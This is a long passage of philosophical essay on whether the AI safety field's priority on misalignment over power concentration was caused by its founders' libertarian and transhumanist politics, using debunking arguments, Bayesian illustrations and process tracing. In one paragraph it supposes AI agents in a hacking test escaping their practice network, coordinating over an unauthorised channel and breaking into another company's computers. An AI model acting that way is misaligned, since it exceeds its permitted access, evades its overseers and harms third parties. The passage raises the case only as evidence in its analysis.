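The sociologist Robert Merton complained that Mannheim never settled how a social position is related to an idea, and listed the different terms Mannheim used for the relation. Critics of the AI safety field can be just as unclear. A belief may fit someone's politics without having come from those politics, and Silva says the field's exclusions are "not an accident" without specifying what caused them.

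### The same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist of science David Bloor proposed a "strong programme" for explaining scientific beliefs sociologically, including those of the natural sciences. Historians have taken a similar approach to accepted science, as Paul Forman did with quantum physics in Weimar Germany.

*Strong Programme*, a set of course notes on Bloor's book, quotes his four requirements. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs and expect some of those causes not to be social. They should be impartial between true and false beliefs, because both need explaining. Their explanations should be symmetrical. In Bloor's words, "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." Their explanations should also be reflexive, so that the same patterns of explanation apply to sociologists.

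Symmetry requires explanations to use the same kinds of cause, though the particular causes can differ. A historian might explain Yudkowsky's alarm about AI by the Extropian mailing list and Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm by his career as an investor. Both causes are social, so this is symmetrical. The historian would break Bloor's rule by explaining Yudkowsky's view by his politics and Andreessen's by saying that he looked at the facts. That would assume that Andreessen is right and present the assumption as history.

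If true beliefs have social causes as well as false ones, finding a social cause cannot mark a belief as false. On Bloor's principles, the political explanation could therefore be entirely correct and misalignment could still deserve to come first. The founders' defenders sometimes reply that the founders worried about misalignment because the arguments are good, but by the same principle that explanation is incomplete. Good arguments don't reach everybody, and the historian still has to explain why these occurred to a few people on a mailing list in the 1990s and not to most computer scientists.

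Bloor's symmetry makes political explanations of belief legitimate as history but removes their power to discredit. It also shows that saying a belief had a political cause explains little. If all the views in a dispute have political causes, the critic has to show how the founders' particular politics led to this priority.

### Good reasons first

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan defended the asymmetry that Bloor rejected. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he set out what he called the arationality assumption, which reserves social explanation for beliefs that their rational merits do not explain. On this view, if someone believes a theory because the evidence supports it, the evidence explains the belief and a sociologist has nothing to add. Sociologists may look to class, politics or ambition to explain beliefs held without evidence or in spite of it.

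On Laudan's rule, a critic who wants to explain the focus on misalignment by politics has to proceed in this order:

1. Find out what reasons the founders had for putting misalignment first.
2. Judge whether those reasons were good enough to explain why they did so.
3. Only if they were not, look for a political cause.

The political explanation often replaces the second step, which is to ask whether the arguments for misalignment risk were good. If they were good, the critic doesn't need the founders' politics, and the people whose views need a social explanation are those who heard the arguments and dismissed them. If they were bad, the critic may explain the founders' view by their politics, but has already shown what is wrong with that view and can only add how they came to hold it. C. S. Lewis recommends the same order when he advises doing the sum before diagnosing the man who believes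 he has a large bank balance.

Laudan's rule concerns whether a belief was reasonable, not whether it was true. The critic therefore has to judge the founders by the arguments and evidence available when they formed their views. Events in the 2020s might show that they were right about the danger of misalignment without showing that they had good reasons in 2000. A forecast that fails may also have been reasonable when it was made.

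The rule also gives different results for different claims. The founders may have had good reasons to think misalignment was a real risk, but weaker reasons to think it mattered more than anything else. If so, their reasons explain the first belief, and politics may help explain why they moved from it to the second. Their neglect of power concentration is even more open to social explanation, because people don't usually neglect a problem as a result of weighing the evidence about it. If the founders never considered who would command an obedient system, they had no reasons for a critic to judge, and their background is an obvious place to look for an explanation.

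The weak point in Laudan's rule is its assumption that reasons and social causes compete, when they often work together. Mannheim observed in his 1925 article that commitments can make people sensitive to certain realities, which other groups acknowledge once someone points them out. Transhumanists spent years imagining minds far more capable than ours, which might be how they came to notice a sound argument about such minds. Both their politics and the argument would then help explain their belief. Bloor seems to me right about the history in such a case, but Laudan's rule is still better for a critic who wants to use the history against the belief, since whether the history counts against it depends on the argument's merits.

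### The critics have politics too

*Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* restates Bloor's requirement of reflexivity as a requirement that sociology's explanations apply to sociology itself. Mannheim had asked for the same thing. CTWG describes his distinction between a "special" use of ideological analysis, which examines only an opponent's views, and a "general" use, for which analysts need the courage to examine their own. He thought history was forcing the general use on everyone. Marxists had first made the concept of ideology a political weapon, and their rivals then turned it against Marxism.

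Critics who put power concentration first also hold political views that would predict their priorities. Someone who has opposed corporate power for years will expect AI companies to abuse theirs. AlgorithmWatch works on how algorithms affect people's rights, and its position paper concludes that accountability deserves more attention. The claim that libertarianism distorted the field can be explained in the same way, since people who dislike libertarians will welcome it. This doesn't show that the critics are wrong, or even that politics caused their views, only that their argument can also be used against them.

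Mannheim's critics thought that this problem ruined his theory. Mayo quotes Otto Dahlke's objection that the theory is self-contradictory because it has to assume its own validity. Alexander von Schelting objected that Mannheim relied on the traditional idea of truth for his own thought while denying it to others. Mannheim accepted that his account came from a particular position, and near the end of his life he wrote that we observe the world "from a moving staircase". That reply works if a social position only limits what someone can see, but not if it makes their beliefs false. Mayo notes that Mannheim at one stage concluded that "all thinking is false", which would make that conclusion false too.

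Beliefs with political causes cannot all be false. In the dispute over AI, some people accept the claim that misalignment deserves more work than power concentration partly because of their politics, and others deny it partly because of theirs. If a political cause made a belief false, both the claim and its denial would be false, which is impossible.

Both views can lose support among people who took them on trust, but the arguments remain, and they may heavily favour one side. The fact that both views have political origins does not make them equally probable.

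Both views have political causes, so a critic who thinks one has lost more credibility needs to show some other difference between them. One side's reasons may be worse, which is Laudan's test. One group's politics might have produced its view under almost any circumstances, while the other group's view responded to evidence. Or one group may be better placed to see the problem. Mayo reports that Mannheim thought some groups could understand a social phenomenon better than others, though no group could understand it completely. People who have lived under unaccountable officials may notice dangers in AI-run policing that a software developer misses, and people who have spent years studying how machines pursue goals may notice dangers that a campaigner misses.

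Neither side can claim to be entirely outside politics. Mannheim hoped that intellectuals might get close, because they come from many classes and share an education that exposes them to conflicting views. Mayo suspects that this hope reflected Mannheim's youth among Budapest intellectuals, who had no firm attachment to any major class. The rationalist community hoped that training people to reason better would have a similar effect. Such training may well help, but outsiders have to judge it by its results.

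Mannheim wanted the sociology of knowledge to combine what is valid in competing views, and the two sides in the AI dispute are easier to combine than they may seem. Misalignment is the danger if a powerful AI system does not do what its makers intend, but if it does, the danger depends on who those makers are and what they want. Accepting both points does not settle which problem deserves more work, since the ranking depends on estimates that people's politics may well influence.

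## If politics did cause the focus, how much should confidence in it fall?

Suppose the critics are right that the founders' libertarian and transhumanist politics caused the field to put misalignment first. How much less confident supporters of that priority should be depends on how much they relied on trust in the founders, and on whether the founders' politics would have led to the same priority even if that priority were wrong.

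### What a debunking argument needs

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified by explaining what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives all such arguments the same form:

1. The causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. The epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

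Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is plainly off track, but most off-track processes are not random. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much, so her opinion doesn't depend on his conduct. To make the same charge against the founders, a critic has to claim that they would have put misalignment first even if power concentration had been the greater danger.

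The causal premise also requires more than finding a cause unrelated to the belief's truth, because every belief has such causes somewhere in its history. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that does not count against his belief in it. Kahane therefore requires the off-track process to explain so much that it leaves no room for a process that tracks the truth.

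Kahane's example is Karl Marx, who had a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Someone has suggested that his views on alienation came from the disease. Even if they did, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have started the belief, and Marx then found good reasons for it and kept believing because of them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, as opposed to post hoc rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also shapes the person's reasons.

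Politics could have caused the field's focus in two ways. Transhumanism may have led Yudkowsky and Bostrom to think about superintelligent machines, after which the arguments persuaded them. In that case, their politics would be like Einstein's lack of musical talent, and would give no reason to doubt the belief. Or their politics may also have decided which arguments they found persuasive. A debunking argument needs this stronger claim, and evidence that the founders met on the Extropian mailing list does not establish that their politics influenced how they weighed arguments there.

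Debunking arguments do the most damage to beliefs that can't be supported by further reasons. Kahane thinks that beliefs about value are often like this, because they ultimately rest on intuitions. If a debunking argument removes the intuition that was someone's only support for a belief, there is usually little point in looking for another justification. The ranking claim partly depends on beliefs of this kind, such as beliefs about how much it matters whether vast numbers of digital people ever exist.

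Kahane argues that anyone who debunks beliefs about value must assume that there are objective truths about value, since a process can't fail to track the truth unless there is a truth to track. He also argues that the same reasoning, applied consistently, threatens far more of our values than the people who use it intend. A critic who dismisses concern for the far future because of its transhumanist origins should be ready to explain why their own conviction that present injustice comes first has better origins.

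People in AI safety sometimes cite their colleagues' agreement as support for their views. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on a similar appeal to attitudes that everybody shares because of evolution. Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation leaves open whether such an attitude is justified, but stops us from citing universal agreement in its favour, because we would all agree whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks this understates the damage when only intuition supports the attitude. A political explanation of the field's priorities would likewise stop people from citing agreement among the founders and their followers in favour of those priorities.

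### White's doubts and Vavova's principle

Some philosophers question whether learning the origins of a belief gives a separate reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless use of the phrase in his title. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his ground for it, so pointing out the cause gives him no reason to give up the belief. Saying "you just believe that because" threatens a belief only when the cause is not also a ground for it.

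*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses causes of that sort, which influence a person's belief without bearing on whether it is true. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, essentially because Europe sounded more exciting. He came to accept the distinction between sentences that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups had heard the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

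Vavova reports that, according to White, Cohen should worry because equally able people reject his view, and the story about Oxford only brings this disagreement to his attention. If White is right, someone who prioritizes misalignment learns nothing from the founders' politics that they could not learn from knowing that intelligent, informed people prioritize power concentration. Vavova replies that a person can have reason to worry even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole population into the same belief, the lack of dissent should not reassure anyone who learns of the brainwashing.

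White also doubts that people need independent proof of their own reliability before they can trust their reasoning. That requirement leads to scepticism about nearly everything, because nobody can check all their reasoning without using some of it. He concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning without such proof. Vavova agrees that the requirement is excessive, but thinks a weaker one is enough.

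She explains it with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. An email then tells her that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, all of whom read the data as the cues had primed them to. The experimenters will not tell her which group she was in. The volunteer cannot reasonably conclude that, because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she was lucky enough not to be primed. Anybody could have been primed, including the experimenter, but the experimenter has no particular reason to suspect it, while the volunteer has evidence that her chance of having been primed was 50 percent.

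Under Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle, people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means setting aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it. People who merely lack proof of their own reliability do not have to revise their beliefs, which is how the principle avoids White's scepticism. The principle also bars both sides of the dispute over AI from assuming their conclusion when they assess the founders. Defenders cannot argue that misalignment is the larger risk and that the founders were therefore lucky to have politics that led them to it, and critics cannot argue that it is the smaller risk and that politics must therefore have misled them.

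Both sides need evidence about the founders' reliability that does not depend on who is right about AI. Vavova imagines two versions of Cohen's story with such evidence. In one, Oxford and Harvard each hire a chef, and one chef secretly adds antidepressants to the food, which make people hold false beliefs that facts cannot change. Cohen doesn't know which university hired that chef, so he should lose confidence in his view. In the other, Harvard's philosophers are charismatic enough to sway their students, while Oxford's are dull. Cohen could then reasonably think the Harvard students were more likely to have gone astray, and keep his view. For the founders, comparable evidence might come from their judgement on questions that have since been settled, where their politics tempted them towards the wrong answer.

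Some would excuse the founders because reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. Someone who gives weight to speculative scenarios and someone who trusts only historical precedent might rank the dangers of AI differently without either being irrational. But a libertarian who demanded strong evidence from anyone proposing a new regulation, yet accepted weak evidence for a machine takeover, would have something to worry about even if both standards were reasonable.

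Vavova does not say how much anyone should revise their confidence. Under her principle, it may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the influence. Sometimes it may be right to worry about a belief without giving it up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they still give the believer a practical reason to act. Someone in AI safety could sensibly respond by reading the best critics of the field's priorities before deciding whether to change their mind.

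### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how far confidence could fall. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that misalignment is a larger risk than power concentration, and then learns that the founders put misalignment first. How much this tells the reader depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the founders' choice is if misalignment is the larger risk than if it is not. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, and the reader multiplies these odds by the ratio.

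Suppose the founders' choice depended on which risk was larger, so that they would choose misalignment with probability 0.8 if it is the larger risk and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so their choosing misalignment raises the reader's odds that it is the larger risk from 3:7 to 12:7, and the reader's confidence from 0.3 to 0.63.

If politics alone decided the matter, the founders would choose misalignment with probability 0.8 in either case. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so confidence would stay at 0.30. A reader who had trusted the founders and now accepts the political explanation should go from 0.63 back to their starting confidence of 0.30.

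Most readers will be unsure which story is right. If they consider the two equally likely before learning what the founders chose, the probability of that choice is still 0.8 if misalignment is the larger risk, but 0.5 (the average of 0.2 and 0.8) if it isn't. The choice is therefore 1.6 times as likely if misalignment is the larger risk, which raises confidence only to 0.41.

| Prior probability that politics alone decided | Likelihood ratio of the founders' choice | Confidence that misalignment is the larger risk |
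|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

A modest suspicion is enough to cause much of the drop in confidence. Going from no suspicion to a one-in-four chance that politics decided the matter lowers the reader's confidence by 14 percentage points, while going from three in four to certainty lowers it by only 5. Critics can therefore weaken an appeal to the founders' judgement without proving the political explanation, but they do have to make it plausible.

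At even odds, the result is 0.41, below the midpoint of 0.30 and 0.63 (about 0.47), because the founders' choice is also evidence about why they made it. Politics made that choice very likely, but truth-tracking founders had only a 0.38 probability of making it, since the reader thought misalignment was probably the smaller risk. After learning what they chose, the reader should think politics about twice as likely as truth-tracking to be the explanation. A reader who started out confident that misalignment is the larger risk would find the same choice much less suspicious.

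Confidence would fall below 0.30 only if the founders' politics pushed them toward the wrong answer. If they would choose misalignment with probability 0.4 when it is the larger risk and 0.8 when it isn't, their choice lowers confidence to 0.18. Such anti-reliable processes are rare, and a critic would need separate evidence that the founders' politics worked this way.

The calculation also assumes that the starting estimate of 0.30 does not depend on the founders. A reader who had never thought about the subject before opening *Superintelligence* may have taken that estimate from Bostrom too. If so, accepting the political explanation should return them to the estimate they would have had without the book, which could be much lower.

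### Screening off

So far the reader has relied only on the founders' word, but the founders also gave arguments. In his post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (14 December 2007), Yudkowsky explains how hearing an argument changes how much it matters who made it. In his example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%, which is sensible because he has only their reputations to go on.

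Now suppose Barry and Charles each give Arthur a full technical case. He understands both, checks the references and finds the two cases equally good. Barry's fame should now make little difference. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who fully knows the arguments has "very little left to learn from authority". Statisticians say in such cases that the argument screens off the authority, meaning that the speaker's identity adds no information once the argument is known.

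A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* liked the conclusion but complained that one could rearrange Yudkowsky's words to show that authority screens off evidence. The reverse doesn't hold because the facts about rocks produce the evidence, which then produces a geologist's opinion. Since the opinion is connected to the rocks only through the evidence, someone who has all of the evidence learns nothing more about the rocks from the opinion, but someone who has only the opinion can still learn from the evidence, because the opinion summarizes it imperfectly.

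In the illustration, suppose that politics alone decided the founders' choice, so the reader's confidence returns to 0.30. The reader then studies an argument that is three times as probable if misalignment is the larger risk as it is if misalignment isn't. The odds go from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, and confidence rises to 0.56. It would rise by the same amount if a socialist or Charles had made the argument, so the political explanation has no effect on this part of the reader's confidence.

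People often count the founders' reasoning twice. Suppose a reader starts at 0.3, multiplies the odds by 4 because the founders chose misalignment, and multiplies them again by 3 because of the argument that persuaded the founders. The reader ends up at 0.84. But if that argument was the founders' reason, the factor of 4 already includes its force. Accepting the political explanation would lower this reader's confidence a lot, while a reader who relied on the argument alone would stay at 0.56.

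Screening off covers only the reasons a reader has assessed. In the illustration, the founders' choice carried a ratio of 4 when they tracked the truth, and this argument carries only 3. A reader who still trusted the founders should suspect that they had other reasons too. A reader can also overestimate how much assessing they have done. Yudkowsky warns on Read the Sequences that people who try to reconsider an idea often just rehearse "cached arguments", repeating them without thinking them through again. Someone who learned the case for misalignment from the founders and can recite it may still be relying mostly on their word.

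### Arguments that people went looking for

Critics can reply that politics may have influenced which arguments there are to assess. A lawyer who wants to prove that a will is forged can find something odd in almost any will, so one oddity is weak evidence of forgery. Similarly, a community that searches mainly for arguments on one side is more likely to find a good one, even if the other side is right.

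The likelihood ratio of 3 could come from a fair search that finds an argument this good with probability 0.6 if misalignment is the larger risk and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose instead that many people spend years looking for reasons to fear misalignment, and would find an equally good argument with probability 0.9 if it is the larger risk and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, so the same argument, word for word, raises the reader's confidence from 0.30 to 0.39 instead of 0.56.

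Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives selection effects as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. These affect both which arguments people discover and which they distribute. Even a community that finds arguments on both sides might share only the alarming ones. He also cites problems in how the community forms its beliefs and the uncertainty that builds up in long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. He still thinks existential risk from AI is important, but objects to treating it as nearly certain.

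Selection can also affect who judges the arguments. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan on the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any pleasant experiences they liked. Most philosophers think that people's reluctance to plug in refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Mulgan noticed that many undergraduates find this unconvincing and that few of those students become professional philosophers, so the consensus among professionals may partly reflect who stayed in the field. Similarly, people who find the case for worrying about misalignment weak are unlikely to spend their careers on it, so agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks.

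The early debate over how fast AI would improve is a more direct example. Some of the founders expected a "fast take-off", in which a system would quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because advocates of a fast take-off had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower one. When others later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view. Someone who assessed the published arguments in 2005 could therefore have been overconfident without making any mistake in following them.

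Selection does not make an argument worthless. In the illustration, confidence still rises from 0.30 to 0.39, and only extreme selection would bring the ratio down to 1. How much selection matters also depends on the kind of argument. A valid proof from true premises is no weaker because its author hoped to find it. Selection does weaken arguments that depend on judgements of plausibility, because readers cannot tell from the argument what its authors left out.

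A reader who suspects one-sided searching can look for the counterarguments that may be missing. Lowering an argument's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 has the same effect as accepting the argument at full strength and then learning of a counterargument that halves the odds. For example, if the argument is that a cautious AI system would still try to seize control, the reader can check whether it accounts for how the threat of detection, or the chance to trade with people, would affect such a system. If a thorough search turns up nothing, the reader can restore some of the weight they took from the argument. If it turns up a good objection, the reader can adjust for that objection instead of guessing how biased the community was.

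Other people have also been looking for arguments against putting misalignment first. Torres has tried hard to show that nobody has a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone, and investors such as Marc Andreessen have a strong incentive to find and publicise a decisive objection. The change of opinion about take-off speeds shows that good objections can persuade people, although it took years. Many more critics have now examined the case for putting misalignment first than had in 2005, so a reduction in confidence that was right then would be too large today.

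Selection affects the rival priority as well. An organisation that works on accountability will collect arguments that AI threatens accountability, so a reader who halves the weight of one side's arguments has to consider doing the same to the other's. Sempere admits a similar risk in his own case, that putting his unease into words risks rationalising it. Nobody has measured how selectively either side has searched for arguments, so any particular discount, including the one in the illustration, is a guess.

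### Evidence that does not come from the founders

When the founders wrote, they had no advanced AI systems to observe, so their case rested on argument. The behaviour of real systems is a different kind of evidence because it does not depend on the founders' judgement. For example, a company might test its AI agents' hacking abilities and allow them to attack only a practice network. Some of the agents might then escape that network, coordinate over an unauthorised channel, and break into another company's computers.

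This would be misalignment, because the agents would be pursuing a goal that their makers did not intend. A sceptic could fairly point out that the company had set them a hacking task, so they might have overreached in pursuing it without any hostile aim. The attack would also fall far short of humanity losing control of AI. But Yudkowsky's politics would explain it much less well than they would explain an essay about hypothetical machines, because libertarian beliefs cannot make software break into a company.

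Such an attack would be evidence against the no-risk claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attack is ten times as probable if capable systems tend to pursue unintended goals as it is if they don't. Someone who gave that tendency a probability of 0.30 should raise it to 0.81.

The attack would be much weaker evidence about the ranking claim, because misalignment could be real and common and still be less dangerous than a small group using AI to rule everyone else. The attack would be nearly as probable under either ranking. If it were 1.1 times as probable when misalignment is the larger risk, it would raise the reader's probability for that ranking from 0.30 to only 0.32. It would also give some support to the other concern, since agents that can coordinate an attack by themselves could presumably also carry one out on somebody's orders. Evidence about the ranking would have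 to compare the two dangers, for example by showing whether developers' ability to make AI systems obey is improving faster than governments' ability to limit who commands them.

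## How could anyone test whether politics was the cause?

How far confidence in the field's priorities should fall depends on how likely it is that politics caused them. Nobody can rerun the 1990s with different founders, but people can state the causal claim precisely enough for evidence to count against it, then look for that evidence in letters, dates and the records of other groups.

### The claim as a counterfactual

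The political explanation can be stated as a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Under this explanation, the field would have ranked the risks differently if the founders had had the same information about AI but different politics.

The condition about information rules out an irrelevant comparison with people who had never heard of self-improving machines. The word "ranked" matters because if social democrats in the founders' place would never have taken up AI risk, politics would explain why the field exists, but not why it put misalignment above power concentration. Torres's account, in which transhumanists fear for the future they hope for, explains why the field exists better than it explains the order of its priorities.

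This counterfactual changes the founders' politics but not the facts about AI. A critic who established it would still not have a debunking argument, which requires that the same politics would have produced the same ranking whatever the facts were.

The counterfactual can also give the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same result. If a camper lights a fire that a friend would otherwise have lit, the camper caused it, although there would have been a fire anyway. Libertarian politics might likewise have produced the founders' ranking, even if a programmer's habits would have led socialists to the same one. Comparing the two groups would then wrongly suggest that politics was not the cause, so a historian also has to study how the founders reached their view.

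### Selection and common causes

The founders' politics and their ranking of risks went together, but that does not show that one produced the other. Suppose libertarians and socialists attend a lecture on superintelligent machines in 1996 and find it equally convincing, but only the libertarians enjoy the speaker's company and stay in touch. Ten years later the field is libertarian, although nobody's politics affected how they judged the lecture. This is selection, in which an idea attracts or keeps people with certain politics.

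Selection could still have affected the ranking, since the people who left might have been the ones to raise power concentration as a risk. A critic could reasonably say that politics shaped the field this way without claiming that it made the founders reason badly.

A common cause would produce the same pattern. A liking for abstract systems might draw a young programmer to both free-market economics and the idea of a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal. If so, changing the programmer's politics would not change their fear of misalignment.

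Following individuals over time could help to show whether the community influenced its members' priorities or selected people who already held them. In the first case, newcomers' priorities should move towards the group's after they join, while in the second they should already match when they arrive. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) instead mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. That figure doesn't separate influence from selection, because people may adopt their co-authors' concerns or choose co-authors who already share them. Roytburg and Miller suggest that disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priority underlie the split, but their network analysis does not test this.

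### Rival explanations

The founders may have put misalignment first because of how fast they expected AI to improve. If a single system took off quickly, nobody would have time to correct a mistake in its goals, and courts and elections could not respond in time. Anyone who accepts this forecast, and also thinks it very hard to give a machine the right goals, has reason to put misalignment first, because a would-be dictator cannot use a system that obeys nobody. Without the belief about difficulty, the same forecast supports ranking dictatorship above misalignment, since whoever commanded the only such system could rule everyone else. If this explanation is right, people's rankings should follow their forecasts of speed and difficulty, whatever their politics.

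Politics may influence the forecast itself, because people who long for superintelligence may be more inclined to believe that it will arrive suddenly. If so, comparing only people who share the forecast would hide the influence of politics.

Misalignment also suited programmers. They could state it as a question about what a system with a given goal will do and work on it alone, whereas preventing a dictatorship takes lawyers, officials and voters. If this is why the founders prioritized misalignment, left-wing programmers should have done the same, and libertarians trained in law or political science should have been more drawn to questions of power.

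The founders may also have considered which danger was more neglected. By 2000, historians, political scientists and human rights organisations had studied dictatorship for generations, while hardly anyone studied superintelligent machines. Founders who thought both dangers serious could sensibly have chosen the more neglected one. If that was their reason, we would expect them to have acknowledged the danger of tyranny and said that others were dealing with it. We would also expect them to have shifted their attention towards tyranny once they noticed that few scholars of dictatorship were studying AI.

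AlgorithmWatch attributes the ranking of AI risks mainly to funders' preferences. If this is right, the ranking should have spread when large grants arrived, and organisations with different donors should have different priorities. But funders could not have caused a ranking that the founders held before they had donors.

### A prediction that fits either outcome

Libertarians fear concentrated state power, and a superintelligent system in a government's hands would concentrate it more than anything in history. Someone who knew only that the founders were libertarians could have predicted that they would put power concentration first. Transhumanism doesn't predict a single priority either. Someone who wants superintelligence might fear that it will destroy the future, that a government will keep it to itself, or, as Marc Andreessen does, that it will be delayed.

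If the founders' politics could just as easily have led them to a different ranking, the ranking they chose is little evidence that politics was the cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that their politics would have led them to rank misalignment first with probability 0.5, and that their forecast of very fast improvement would have led them to do so with probability 0.8. Someone who considers these the only two explanations, and starts out thinking them equally likely, should lower the probability of the political one from 50% to 38% on learning that the founders ranked misalignment first.

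To make the political explanation refutable, a critic has to name a particular belief, how it led to the ranking, and what else it should have caused. For example, the critic might propose that the founders expected governments to abuse power but private owners in a free market to behave well, so when they imagined an obedient superintelligence, they pictured a private developer in charge and did not ask what the developer would do with it.

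A historian can check that version. If it is true, the founders should have warned in their early writings about governments seizing AI, said little about developers doing so, and preferred private to public control. Members of the circle who distrusted companies should have raised the risk from developers more often. It would seriously weaken this version if the founders repeatedly worried in those writings about what a private developer might do with an obedient system, or if socialists on the same mailing lists ignored the problem just as much. Both findings would be compatible with the vaguer claim that libertarian and transhumanist politics somehow favoured a focus on misalignment.

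### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. The investigator works out what traces the supposed cause should have left along the way, and looks for them. Political scientists call a test that the claim must pass to remain plausible a hoop test. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city on the night of the crime. Proof that he was abroad clears him, but proof that he was there is only weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as a film of the suspect firing the gun. Finding the film nearly settles the matter, but not finding it does little to clear him.

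The two sorts of evidence have different likelihood ratios. Suppose a historian would find that the founders' political commitments came before their ranking with probability 0.95 if politics was the cause, and 0.6 if it wasn't. Finding that order multiplies the odds of the political explanation by only 1.6, but finding the reverse order divides them by 8. Now suppose a revealing letter would turn up with probability 0.3 if politics was the cause, and 0.02 if it wasn't. Finding one would multiply the odds by 15, and failing to find one would lower them by less than a third. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a critic should want both sorts of evidence.

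| Test | Evidence the claim must survive | Evidence only the claim would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Other communities | Some groups with different politics and the same information rank the risks differently | Groups with the same training, forecasts and funding, but different politics, rank the risks differently |
| Timing | The founders held their politics before they ranked the risks | A founder's ranking changed soon after his politics did, with no new argument or evidence in between |
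| Internal dissent | Allies with different politics sometimes disagreed about the ranking | A founder privately dismissed power concentration for a political reason, such as trust in markets |

Each test can mislead. Comparing the founders with a group that has different politics is useful only if that group considered the question independently. Socialists who learned about AI risk from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, may have taken their ranking from the book. People may also publish a belief years after forming it, so private letters are better evidence of timing than essays. Agreement among allies may mean that politics made no difference, but it may also mean that those who disagreed had already left the group.

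### A precedent for the timing test

The historian Paul Forman relied largely on timing to explain a scientific idea by its surroundings. His 1971 study, available in Portuguese as *A Cultura de Weimar, a Causalidade e a Teoria Quântica, 1918-1927* (1983), concerns German-speaking physicists and causality. They generally took causality to mean strict determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens later. The quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926 gave only probabilities, and physicists soon declared the failure of causality to be one of its basic principles.

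Forman argued that many German physicists had wanted to be rid of causality before quantum mechanics was developed. In the summer of 1918 they expected victory, bigger institutes and public esteem. After the defeat they faced an educated public that had turned against analytical reason. Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, which most German physicists read, set destiny against causality and made the physicist a symbol of a culture in decay. In a later chapter, *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity* (2022), Forman restates his conclusion that this climate led physicists to "ardently hope for, actively search for, and willingly embrace" a quantum mechanics without causality.

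Germany's defeat could not have started the movement if physicists were already renouncing causality before 1918, and quantum mechanics would have been enough to explain it if they began only after 1925. Forman found no sign of the movement among German physicists before 1919, and then a series of renunciations before 1925, often in addresses to general academic audiences. The first came from the Viennese experimentalist Franz Exner, who did not mention quanta.

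Forman also looked for direct traces of Spengler's influence. In a letter to Max Born in January 1920, Albert Einstein commented on Spengler and then immediately admitted that causality troubled him too. A month later, Wilhelm Wien defended causality in a lecture that answered Spengler by name. These examples show that physicists connected Spengler with causality, but in neither does a physicist say that he gave up causality to please the public.

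Exner is a difficulty for Forman as well as a help. He was about seventy when he published his lectures, and Forman found almost nothing of the Weimar mood in them. *Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy* (Stöltzner 2003) argues that they belong to a tradition of "Vienna Indeterminism" that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann's lectures on gas theory in the 1890s. *Vienna Indeterminism II* (Stöltzner 2002) uses the same tradition to explain how Richard von Mises, whom Forman counts among the converts of 1921, could consider indeterminism before quantum mechanics existed. If this is right, the idea was available in Vienna before the war, and Weimar culture may only have made it popular. Forman disputes this account. His fellowship project description, *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”* (CHSTM), proposes to critically examine the rival thesis, which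 he says historians and philosophers of physics increasingly cite with approval.

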